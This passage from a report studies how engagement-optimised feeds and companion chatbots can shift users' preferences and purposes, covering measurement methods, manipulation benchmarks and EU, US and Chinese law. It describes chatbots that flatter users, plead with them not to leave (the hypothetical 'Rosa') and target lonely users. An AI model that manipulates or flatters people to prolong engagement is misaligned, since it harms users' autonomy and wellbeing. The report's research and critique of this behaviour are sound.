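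It is much harder to say what caused a change in one person. Suppose a trial finds that 6 in every 100 people with the ordinary version give up a long-held aim within a year, compared with 4 in every 100 with the other version. At least 2 of the 6 must have given up because of the ordinary version. It could be all 6, if the ordinary version also kept some people going who would have given up with the other one. So for someone like Petra, who used the ordinary version and left her choir, the chance that it made the difference is between one in three and certainty. More participants would make the 6 and the 4 more precise but would not show where in that range the chance lies. Her messages might help narrow it, for instance if she was looking forward to a concert until the chatbot called singing a distraction.

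### Estimating shifts before release

A trial exposes people to the system in order to find out what it does to them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting its effects before release. They represent a person's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and each post as another list, x. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results gives u·x, the value that the person gets from engaging with the post. The method then has four steps:

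1. Collect records of the posts that earlier recommenders showed people and the ones they chose.
2. Train a model to estimate each person's next preferences from their history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the model learns by predicting the person's next choice, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.
3. Let the new recommender select posts for a simulated person, predict what they choose, add that choice to their history, and repeat.
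4. Do this for many simulated people, and compare how their preferences change under different recommenders.

To judge the changes, Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad one. They choose some "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust, and treat large departures from them as a warning. The simplest safe shift is no change at all. Another is the "natural preference shift", which is how a person's preferences would change if a recommender showed them posts at random. The distance between the changes that a recommender causes and the safe ones is:

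D = Σ E[uₜ·xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ·xₜ]

Here xₜ is the post the person chooses at step t, uₜ is their preferences under the recommender, uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences they would have had under the safe shift, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The distance is large when the person engages with posts they would not have valued without the recommender's influence.

With invented numbers, Petra's case might look like this:

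| Who is judging | Water post | Choir recording |
|---|---|---|
| Petra as the feed has changed her | 9 | 4 |
| Petra in January | 2 | 8 |
| Petra after a year of random posts | 3 | 7 |
| **Sum** | **14** | **19** |

The water post adds 7 to the distance from her January preferences and 6 to the distance from her natural ones. A recommender trained only on engagement would choose it, because it scores 9 and the choir recording scores 4. Carroll and colleagues' penalised objective adds the other two judgements to the first, each with a weight that the designer sets. With equal weights, the choir recording scores 19 and the water post scores 14.

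They tested the method on simulated users, with equal weights:

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| **Combined score** | **6.33** | **16.05** |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept people's preferences much closer to the safe ones. The rise in the combined score is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that score. Carroll and colleagues also deliberately built a simulation in which ordinary reinforcement learning would shift people's preferences.

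In those tests, the recommenders learned from the simulated users themselves, and the researchers knew the users' true preferences. A company would have to rely on the trained model of its users, which was less accurate. Its estimates put the recommenders in the right order but made the unpenalised one look safer than it was. Measured by users' natural preferences, that recommender had an estimated value of 2.05 and a true value of −1.09. A company that looked only at that estimate might have released the recommender.

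The method also covers only the preferences behind people's immediate choices. Carroll and colleagues say it isn't well suited to long-term preferences, and a purpose lasts even longer than those.

### Why a random feed is a doubtful baseline

Carroll and colleagues would like to know how people would change if they could see and consider everything available, without a recommender narrowing it down. They use random posts as an approximation. But a random feed also influences people, because it shows them more of whatever others post most, and the resulting changes aren't especially natural. If most posts are about football and celebrities, Petra will see a great deal of both and hardly any choral music, and she may lose interest in singing.

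*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, a later paper with the same lead researcher, raises the possibility that people's natural shifts could make them more polarised. It lists other possible baselines, including a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all, but each has problems. A chronological feed depends on whom Petra follows, which the old algorithm influenced. A competitor's recommender may also be optimised for engagement. Without any platform, she might have watched television all evening. Choosing a baseline requires judging what sort of influence is acceptable, which the distance formula can't do.

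The paper also describes a proposal by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues. Under this proposal, designers name a "delicate state", the parts of a person that a system should have no incentive to change, such as beliefs or moods. They then specify how that state would naturally develop. This makes the designers' choice more explicit but doesn't remove it. The 2024 comparison of eight objectives found a further problem with scoring by natural preferences, which would have led the assistant to push Derek into becoming a poet.

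### Testing a system for manipulative behaviour

Researchers can also test what a system does without measuring any change in its users. Several benchmarks, or standard sets of test prompts, test for manipulative behaviour in chatbots. *DarkBench* (2025), by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, uses 660 prompts to test for six "dark patterns", including flattery and attempts to keep the user talking. *INTIMA* (2025), by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, uses 368 prompts to test whether a chatbot encourages companionship or maintains boundaries. For example, if a user says the chatbot is the only one who understands them, it could return the compliment or mention that it is a program.

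A chatbot's score on such a test doesn't show how much it changes people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measured both with 10,101 participants in Britain, India and the United States. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successfully it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The test may count a clumsy guilt trip as manipulation even if it persuades nobody, and may barely register a well-timed compliment that keeps someone talking.

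Short tests also miss behaviour that appears only with certain people or after many messages, as the chatbot that singled out 2% of its users showed. To look for such behaviour, researchers could have a language model play the same user twice, changing only whether she mentions being lonely, and see whether the chatbot pleads harder with the lonely one. They could also simulate a user with a long-held aim. A simulated Petra might say in her fortieth message that she has a rehearsal tonight, and the researchers could count how often the chatbot wishes her luck and how often it suggests one more look at the data. These tests can reveal a tactic but not its effect on a person's life, because a simulated user has no real purpose to lose.

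The instructions a company gives its chatbot are weaker evidence than the chatbot's behaviour. In the larger study, the career chatbot was instructed not to be overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions, but Nepal and colleagues found that it praised or reassured people in 52% of its messages and challenged them in 1.2%. It followed a countable rule much better, keeping 72% of its replies within a two-sentence limit. The researchers recommend replacing vague instructions with countable ones, such as no more than one phrase of praise per reply, and then checking the transcripts.

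### Getting the data

Companies hold most of the evidence these methods require, and they have reasons not to share it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that most popular recommenders are secret, partly because people would exploit the details to promote their own posts. A published finding of manipulation would also damage the company that supplied the data. When Twitter released part of its code in 2023, it left out the internal settings of its trained models, which the paper describes as the most important component for this kind of research.

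Outsiders have found ways around some of this. Zhao and colleagues' browser extension blocked 36 web addresses for AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. But it worked only in Chrome, so the researchers had to rely on participants to report whether they had used a different assistant on their phones. Extensions can also reorder a feed, as Stray and colleagues' did, but they can't retrain the recommender that supplies the posts. Researchers who build their own chatbot control everything about it, but they are studying a product that nobody uses outside the experiment.

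Privacy is also an obstacle. To trace a change in purpose, researchers may have to link a person's survey answers to months of conversations about their marriage, health and work. Nepal and colleagues found no direct identifiers in their transcripts but still published conversations only in paraphrase, because details such as a school or a friend's first name could identify someone. A company could reduce the risk by letting independent researchers run their analysis on its computers and take away only the totals.

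Legal rights to platform data may give outsiders access to some records, but don't let them run experiments. Companies already assign users at random to different versions of a system and record what they do for weeks afterwards. To detect effects on users' sense of purpose, companies would have to run some of these tests for longer, ask users what they care about before and after, and let outsiders analyse the answers.

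## What the law forbids and what it misses

Lawmakers have written about manipulation, addiction, dependency and harm, but hardly at all about purpose. If an app wrongly changed what someone lives for, a lawyer would have to present the change as one of those four. For example, Walter gave up his Thursday card game after he started talking to Rosa, his companion chatbot. Suppose Rosa answered "Please don't leave, I need you!" whenever he said he was off to play cards, and the company kept this behaviour because it brought users back.

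### The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, notes that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and that the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on it two days later. An amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The amendment added two bans, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes as covering sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. It kept the bans on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) and (b).

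Point (a) has four elements. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the conditions are cumulative, so a regulator has to establish all of them:

1. Technique: the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. Distortion of behaviour: the objective or the effect is to change materially how a person or group behaves.
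3. Impaired decision: the technique appreciably weakens people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
4. Significant harm: this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to somebody else.

Rosa's plea isn't subliminal, since Walter reads every word of it. It may be deceptive, because Rosa doesn't need anything, although Walter knows he is talking to software. It looks most like a manipulative technique. The Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, cover techniques that people notice but can't resist, so the plea's openness is no defence, even though it would be on some philosophers' accounts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even if nobody meant to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to require that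 intention.

The company's own tests would be the best evidence of distorted behaviour. In the farewell experiment, this same plea kept people only 26 seconds longer than a neutral reply. A lawyer would struggle to call that a material distortion, but could more easily argue this if Walter missed his bus every Thursday. If he felt guilty and hung his coat up again, the lawyer could also point to that moment as a decision and argue that Rosa had impaired it.

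Missing one game of cards isn't significant harm, but the recitals allow for harm that accumulates over time. The guidelines give the example of a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent on it, which can lead to suicidal behaviour.

The impaired decision would be the hardest element to prove for a slow change in purpose. Walter never decided to give up his friends. He stayed in one Thursday and then another, and after some months they stopped ringing. Even if a court treated this as one decision, someone would have to show that he wouldn't have drifted away without Rosa, although his hip and his grief were also keeping him at home. A large research trial might not settle the question. A court that decides what is more likely than not would need to know whether the chance that the app made the difference was above one half, and the trial in the earlier example could only place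 it between one in three and certainty. It helps that point (a) also covers effects on "a group of persons", because researchers can establish an average effect much more easily than they can show what caused Walter to withdraw.

The harm element could fail even if nobody disputed the facts. The recitals refer to physical and psychological health and to financial interests. Petra's lapsed qualification might count, since it probably cost her money. Leaving the choir probably wouldn't count, especially if she testified that she had never had a clearer sense of purpose.

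Walter's lawyer might do better with point (b), which bans exploiting a vulnerability that comes from someone's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". It still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. Walter's age and his hip could both bring him within it, but only if Rosa exploited them. Pleading with someone who happens to be old isn't enough. Loneliness isn't on the list, and it's debatable whether it counts as a social situation.

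### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is better suited to social media feeds than to companion chatbots. Its main rules apply to online platforms, which spread users' posts to the public, so those rules usually won't cover a chatbot that talks to one person in private.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A regulator doesn't have to prove harm. But the article excludes practices that EU consumer and data protection law already cover, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out, and this narrows its scope considerably. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for a deceptive interface, because X sold blue "verified"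 ticks without properly checking buyers' identities.

The rules on systemic risk matter more for a slow change. The largest platforms have to assess the risks that their design creates, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission can therefore act on a poor risk assessment without tracing what happened to any particular user. It reached three preliminary findings of this kind in 2026:

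- In February, against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, which the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists together as addictive features.
- In July, against Facebook and Instagram, reported in Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).
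- In November, against the recommendation system behind TikTok's "For You" feed.

In February, the Commission said that constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, an analysis by the law firm Schjødt, notes that the Commission wants TikTok to redesign its core features instead of offering optional controls.

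The November case comes closest to regulating engagement optimisation itself. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that officials described it as the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They argue that a video about sadness or dieting may be harmless when seen once but damaging the five-hundredth time. They said they had enough evidence without seeing the exact algorithm, because they had TikTok's internal documents and could test the feed from outside.

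The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what people explicitly say they want to see instead of how long they watch. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual turnover. Relying on stated preferences might have helped Petra if she had told her feed in June that she wanted more singing and less about water, but by December she would have asked for the opposite.

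The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep such a feed once they had chosen it, because the apps kept switching them back to the profiled one. The right to choose is useful, but it helps less once a feed has changed whom someone follows, as happened to some people in the experiment on X.

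Under Article 40, approved researchers can request internal data from these platforms to study systemic risks, and others can get access to public data. The fine against X was also for obstructing access to public data, and in October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok on the same subject. The most useful records may come from experiments that platforms have already run. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had withheld protections against repetitive harmful content from a control group of about 10% of its users. One of them was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing that group with everyone else could provide strong evidence of what the feed does, although it wouldn't show by itself what caused one boy's death.

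### Two European proposals on addictive design and dependency

The Commission published its proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. If adopted, the Act would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border breaches. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) observes that the Act and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would together put the term "addictive design" into the operative part of EU legislation for the first time.

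Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every business that deals with consumers online, including companion apps. It would be enough to show that an interface was likely to manipulate people, without proving that it had. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) describes a further list of ten practices that would be illegal in all circumstances, including repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. If Rosa pleads every time Walter says goodbye, that seems to fit the description, as long as the list covers decisions to leave a conversation. It might well do so, because the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A company could then break consumer law by pressuring Walter to keep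 talking, even if he spent no money.

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks. It also covers some AI interactions, and Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向"成瘾设计"开刀* (2026) ("EU plans to take the knife to 'addictive design'") reports that a draft included systems that prolong conversations by simulating a relationship. For the most part, companies would have to let people turn these features off. The Commission considered having them off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and users' experience. An off switch is useful to someone who wants to use an app less, but it would do little for Petra, who would have no reason to use it.

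The KIDS Act would go further for children. According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends*, chatbots accessible to minors, whether companions or general assistants, would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also couldn't reuse what a child had told them in earlier conversations, except for safety. Roeingh points out that memory can protect a child, for instance one who mentioned suicide the night before. The evidence that memory causes dependency is also weak, since memory made little difference in the large UK trial, though all the participants were adults.

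Roeingh also doubts that a provider can predict when attachment will become dependency. Dependency can develop without any single message looking harmful. A teenager who confides in a chatbot every evening may be relying on it too much or just be fond of it, and a ten-year-old may respond differently from a seventeen-year-old.

### American statutes and the Federal Trade Commission

American states have mostly regulated what companion chatbots must disclose and how they must respond to a crisis. New York's law, which has applied since 5 November 2025, requires a companion chatbot to tell users that it isn't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while the conversation continues. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

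California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a similar procedure and a notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that requirement, which was the one closest to addressing engagement optimisation. Under both laws, Rosa could plead with Walter every Thursday as long as the company gave the notices and had its crisis procedure.

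Washington's HB 2225, a 2026 law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires operators to prevent manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with a minor, such as acting distressed or abandoned when the user wants to end the conversation. This covers the kind of plea Walter's case involves, but it doesn't protect Walter because he is an adult.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm. The FTC can issue such orders without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. To stop a practice as "unfair", it would have to show a substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. A company would argue that Walter can avoid the injury by closing the app.

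### What the courts decided in 2026

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube. A 20-year-old woman had sued them over harm to her mental health. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), this was the first time a US jury had held major social media companies liable for addictive design. The $6 million in damages was trivial for companies of that size, but thousands of similar claims were pending. Both companies said they would appeal.

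Under California law, negligence has to be a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, so the jury didn't have to find that the apps were the only cause of the woman's troubles. Family problems or an earlier illness could also have contributed. This test would suit Petra better than one that required a single cause, since her son's departure clearly mattered too. But she would still need an injury that the law recognises, such as depression. A change of purpose that she welcomes almost certainly wouldn't qualify.

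A verdict also binds only the companies in the case, and outsiders learn even less from a settlement than from a verdict. TikTok has settled a case in Alabama, but EU officials told Martin that the settlement "does not go as deep" into TikTok's recommendation system as their own findings.

In the best-known chatbot case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply involved with one of the app's characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot's design had caused the death, or how much the boy's other difficulties had contributed.

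### China's rules on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued a national regulation aimed specifically at emotional interaction with AI on 10 April 2026. It took effect on 15 July. The regulation applies to services offered to the public that imitate human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists emotional dependency and psychological harm among the risks that prompted it. Services may not generate content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

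The December 2025 draft addressed what a company was trying to achieve. It would have forbidden providers to make it a design goal to replace people's social contact, control their psychology or induce addiction. It would also have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave, so a provider couldn't have kept Rosa's plea as an obstacle to Walter's exit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI policy, which had earlier focused on how AI would affect existing controls on online content.

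### What each rule requires someone to show

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Intent | Technique or design | Effect or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Art. 5(1)(a) | In force | Not needed if the effect is shown | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Distorted behaviour, an impaired decision and actual or likely significant harm |
| AI Act, Art. 5(1)(b) | In force | Not needed if the effect is shown | Exploiting a listed vulnerability | Distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm |
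| DSA, Art. 25 | In force | Not needed | Deceptive or manipulative interface | Interference with free and informed decisions |
| DSA, systemic risk | In force | Not needed | Failure to assess or reduce a risk | A risk to users in general |
| Digital Fairness Act, Art. 10 | Proposed | Not needed | Deceptive or manipulative interface | Likely effect, or none for practices on the banned list |
| Digital Fairness Act, Art. 17 | Proposed | Not needed | Addictive feature without the required controls | None beyond the feature's tendency to encourage overuse |
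| KIDS Act, Art. 14 | Proposed | Not needed | Simulated relationship, for minors | Likely emotional dependency |
| New York and California companion laws | In force | Not needed | Missing notice or crisis procedure | None in New York; an injury for a private claim in California |
| Washington's HB 2225 | In force from January 2027 | Not needed for most techniques | Manipulative technique used on a minor | A prolonged emotional relationship |
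| US negligence law | In force | Not needed | Unreasonably careless design | An injury that the design helped to cause |
| China's draft of December 2025 | Replaced by the final rules | A prohibited design goal | Features that serve the goal | None for the ban on goals |

Hardly any of these rules require proof that anyone meant to manipulate. They differ mainly in whether a regulator must link a design to harm to people, which the newer European proposals mostly don't require.

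### The case for regulating design and objectives

Waiting for proof of harm favours the company, which has most of the data and can change its product before anyone finishes a study. A trial of the effect on users' sense of purpose would need to run for at least a year, whereas a regulator can find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot pleads with users. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative and addictive designs stem predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, punishing individual designs will leave those business models in place. Domínguez de Olazábal adds that existing consumer law often prohibits deceptive design, but that making regulators prove unfairness case by case hasn't stopped such design from spreading.

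Companies such as Apple, Google and TikTok use the same fact to argue against new legislation. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that they told the Commission in its consultation that existing EU law already addresses these harms. Better enforcement might achieve a lot, but it wouldn't close the gap for companion apps, which the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces mostly doesn't cover.

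Rules on design can also target the wrong tactics. They can ban arm-grabbing and guilt trips by name and still miss the polite "one more thing" that kept people longest. Regulating what a system is optimised for would cover tactics nobody has thought of yet, but a weak rule would be easy to satisfy. The KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals to recommend posts to children. Read literally, that would let a platform comply by adding one other signal with a tiny weight.

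A better rule on objectives would need to cover how a company chooses between versions as well as how it trains them, and specify what may replace engagement. Stated preferences are the obvious candidate, and the Commission has chosen them in the TikTok case. However, the Twitter simulation showed that ranking by them can hide posts written by users' political opponents. That may be an acceptable trade-off, but a regulator who orders the change should know about it.

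### Free expression

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The Court left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave. A company that defends its feed by saying it just gives people what they click on may therefore weaken its claim that the feed is its own speech.

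In September 2025, a federal appeals court allowed most of California's law against "addictive feeds" for minors but blocked its requirement to hide like counts by default, because that requirement regulated the content of what users saw. The like-count rule, which might have helped Marek if he had been a teenager, was therefore harder to defend than a rule about ranking.

The posts in Petra's feed are lawful political speech about a public service. If a regulator capped the number she could see, it would restrict what she can read and what the campaigners can say to her, as well as what the company can do. Rules on notifications, or on pleading with users who try to leave, raise this problem much less sharply because they leave her free to read everything she asks for.

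### Paternalism

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill on children's companion chatbots in October 2025, saying it might amount to banning minors from using them altogether. The objection is stronger for adults, because someone like Walter may enjoy Rosa's neediness and think it is nobody else's business.

But many people want help controlling their own use, as most participants in the screen-time experiment did. According to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action*, 70% of respondents to the consultation on the Digital Fairness Act wanted binding rules on addictive design. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that among those who supported EU action, 58% preferred addictive features to be off by default. People who answer consultations aren't a representative sample, so these figures show that the demand exists but not how common it is.

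Defaults seem easier to defend than bans because they leave the choice with the user. If Rosa didn't plead by default, Walter could still ask for a companion that did. The company would lose only users who had never wanted the pleading, and if there were enough of them to damage its business, that would be a reason for requiring the default.

### Officials deciding which purposes are good

A law against changing people's values would cover churches, trade unions, novelists and most good teachers. Limiting it to changes for the worse would require somebody to decide which changes are worse, and that person could have a conflict of interest. Petra, for example, spends her evenings accusing a water company of hiding something. The officials who assessed whether her new purpose was healthy might work for the government that was supposed to be supervising that company. If the pattern in her spreadsheet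 is real, they would have good reason to judge the choir healthier for her.

China's rules make the concern about political misuse less hypothetical. Their aims include protecting national security and public interests as well as citizens' rights, according to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026). An official who can protect lonely users by forbidding chatbots from fostering unhealthy dependence could use similar powers against a chatbot that encourages people to complain about the government.

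European regulators have also made some such judgements. The remedy they want from TikTok is neutral, because it would give users more of whatever they explicitly asked for. But they built the case on videos about sadness, isolation and body image, which meant deciding that a thousand of those are worse than a thousand videos about football. That decision is easy to defend when psychiatrists can link the videos to illness, but a similar one would be much harder to defend if a feed had led a contented bookkeeper to become a campaigner who was also content.

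Regulators can avoid the question by judging only the method, not the purpose. For example, they could require a chatbot to accept a user's first goodbye without deciding whether a Thursday is better spent playing cards or with Rosa. That rule would have let Walter catch his bus, but it wouldn't have helped Petra, who never tried to leave.
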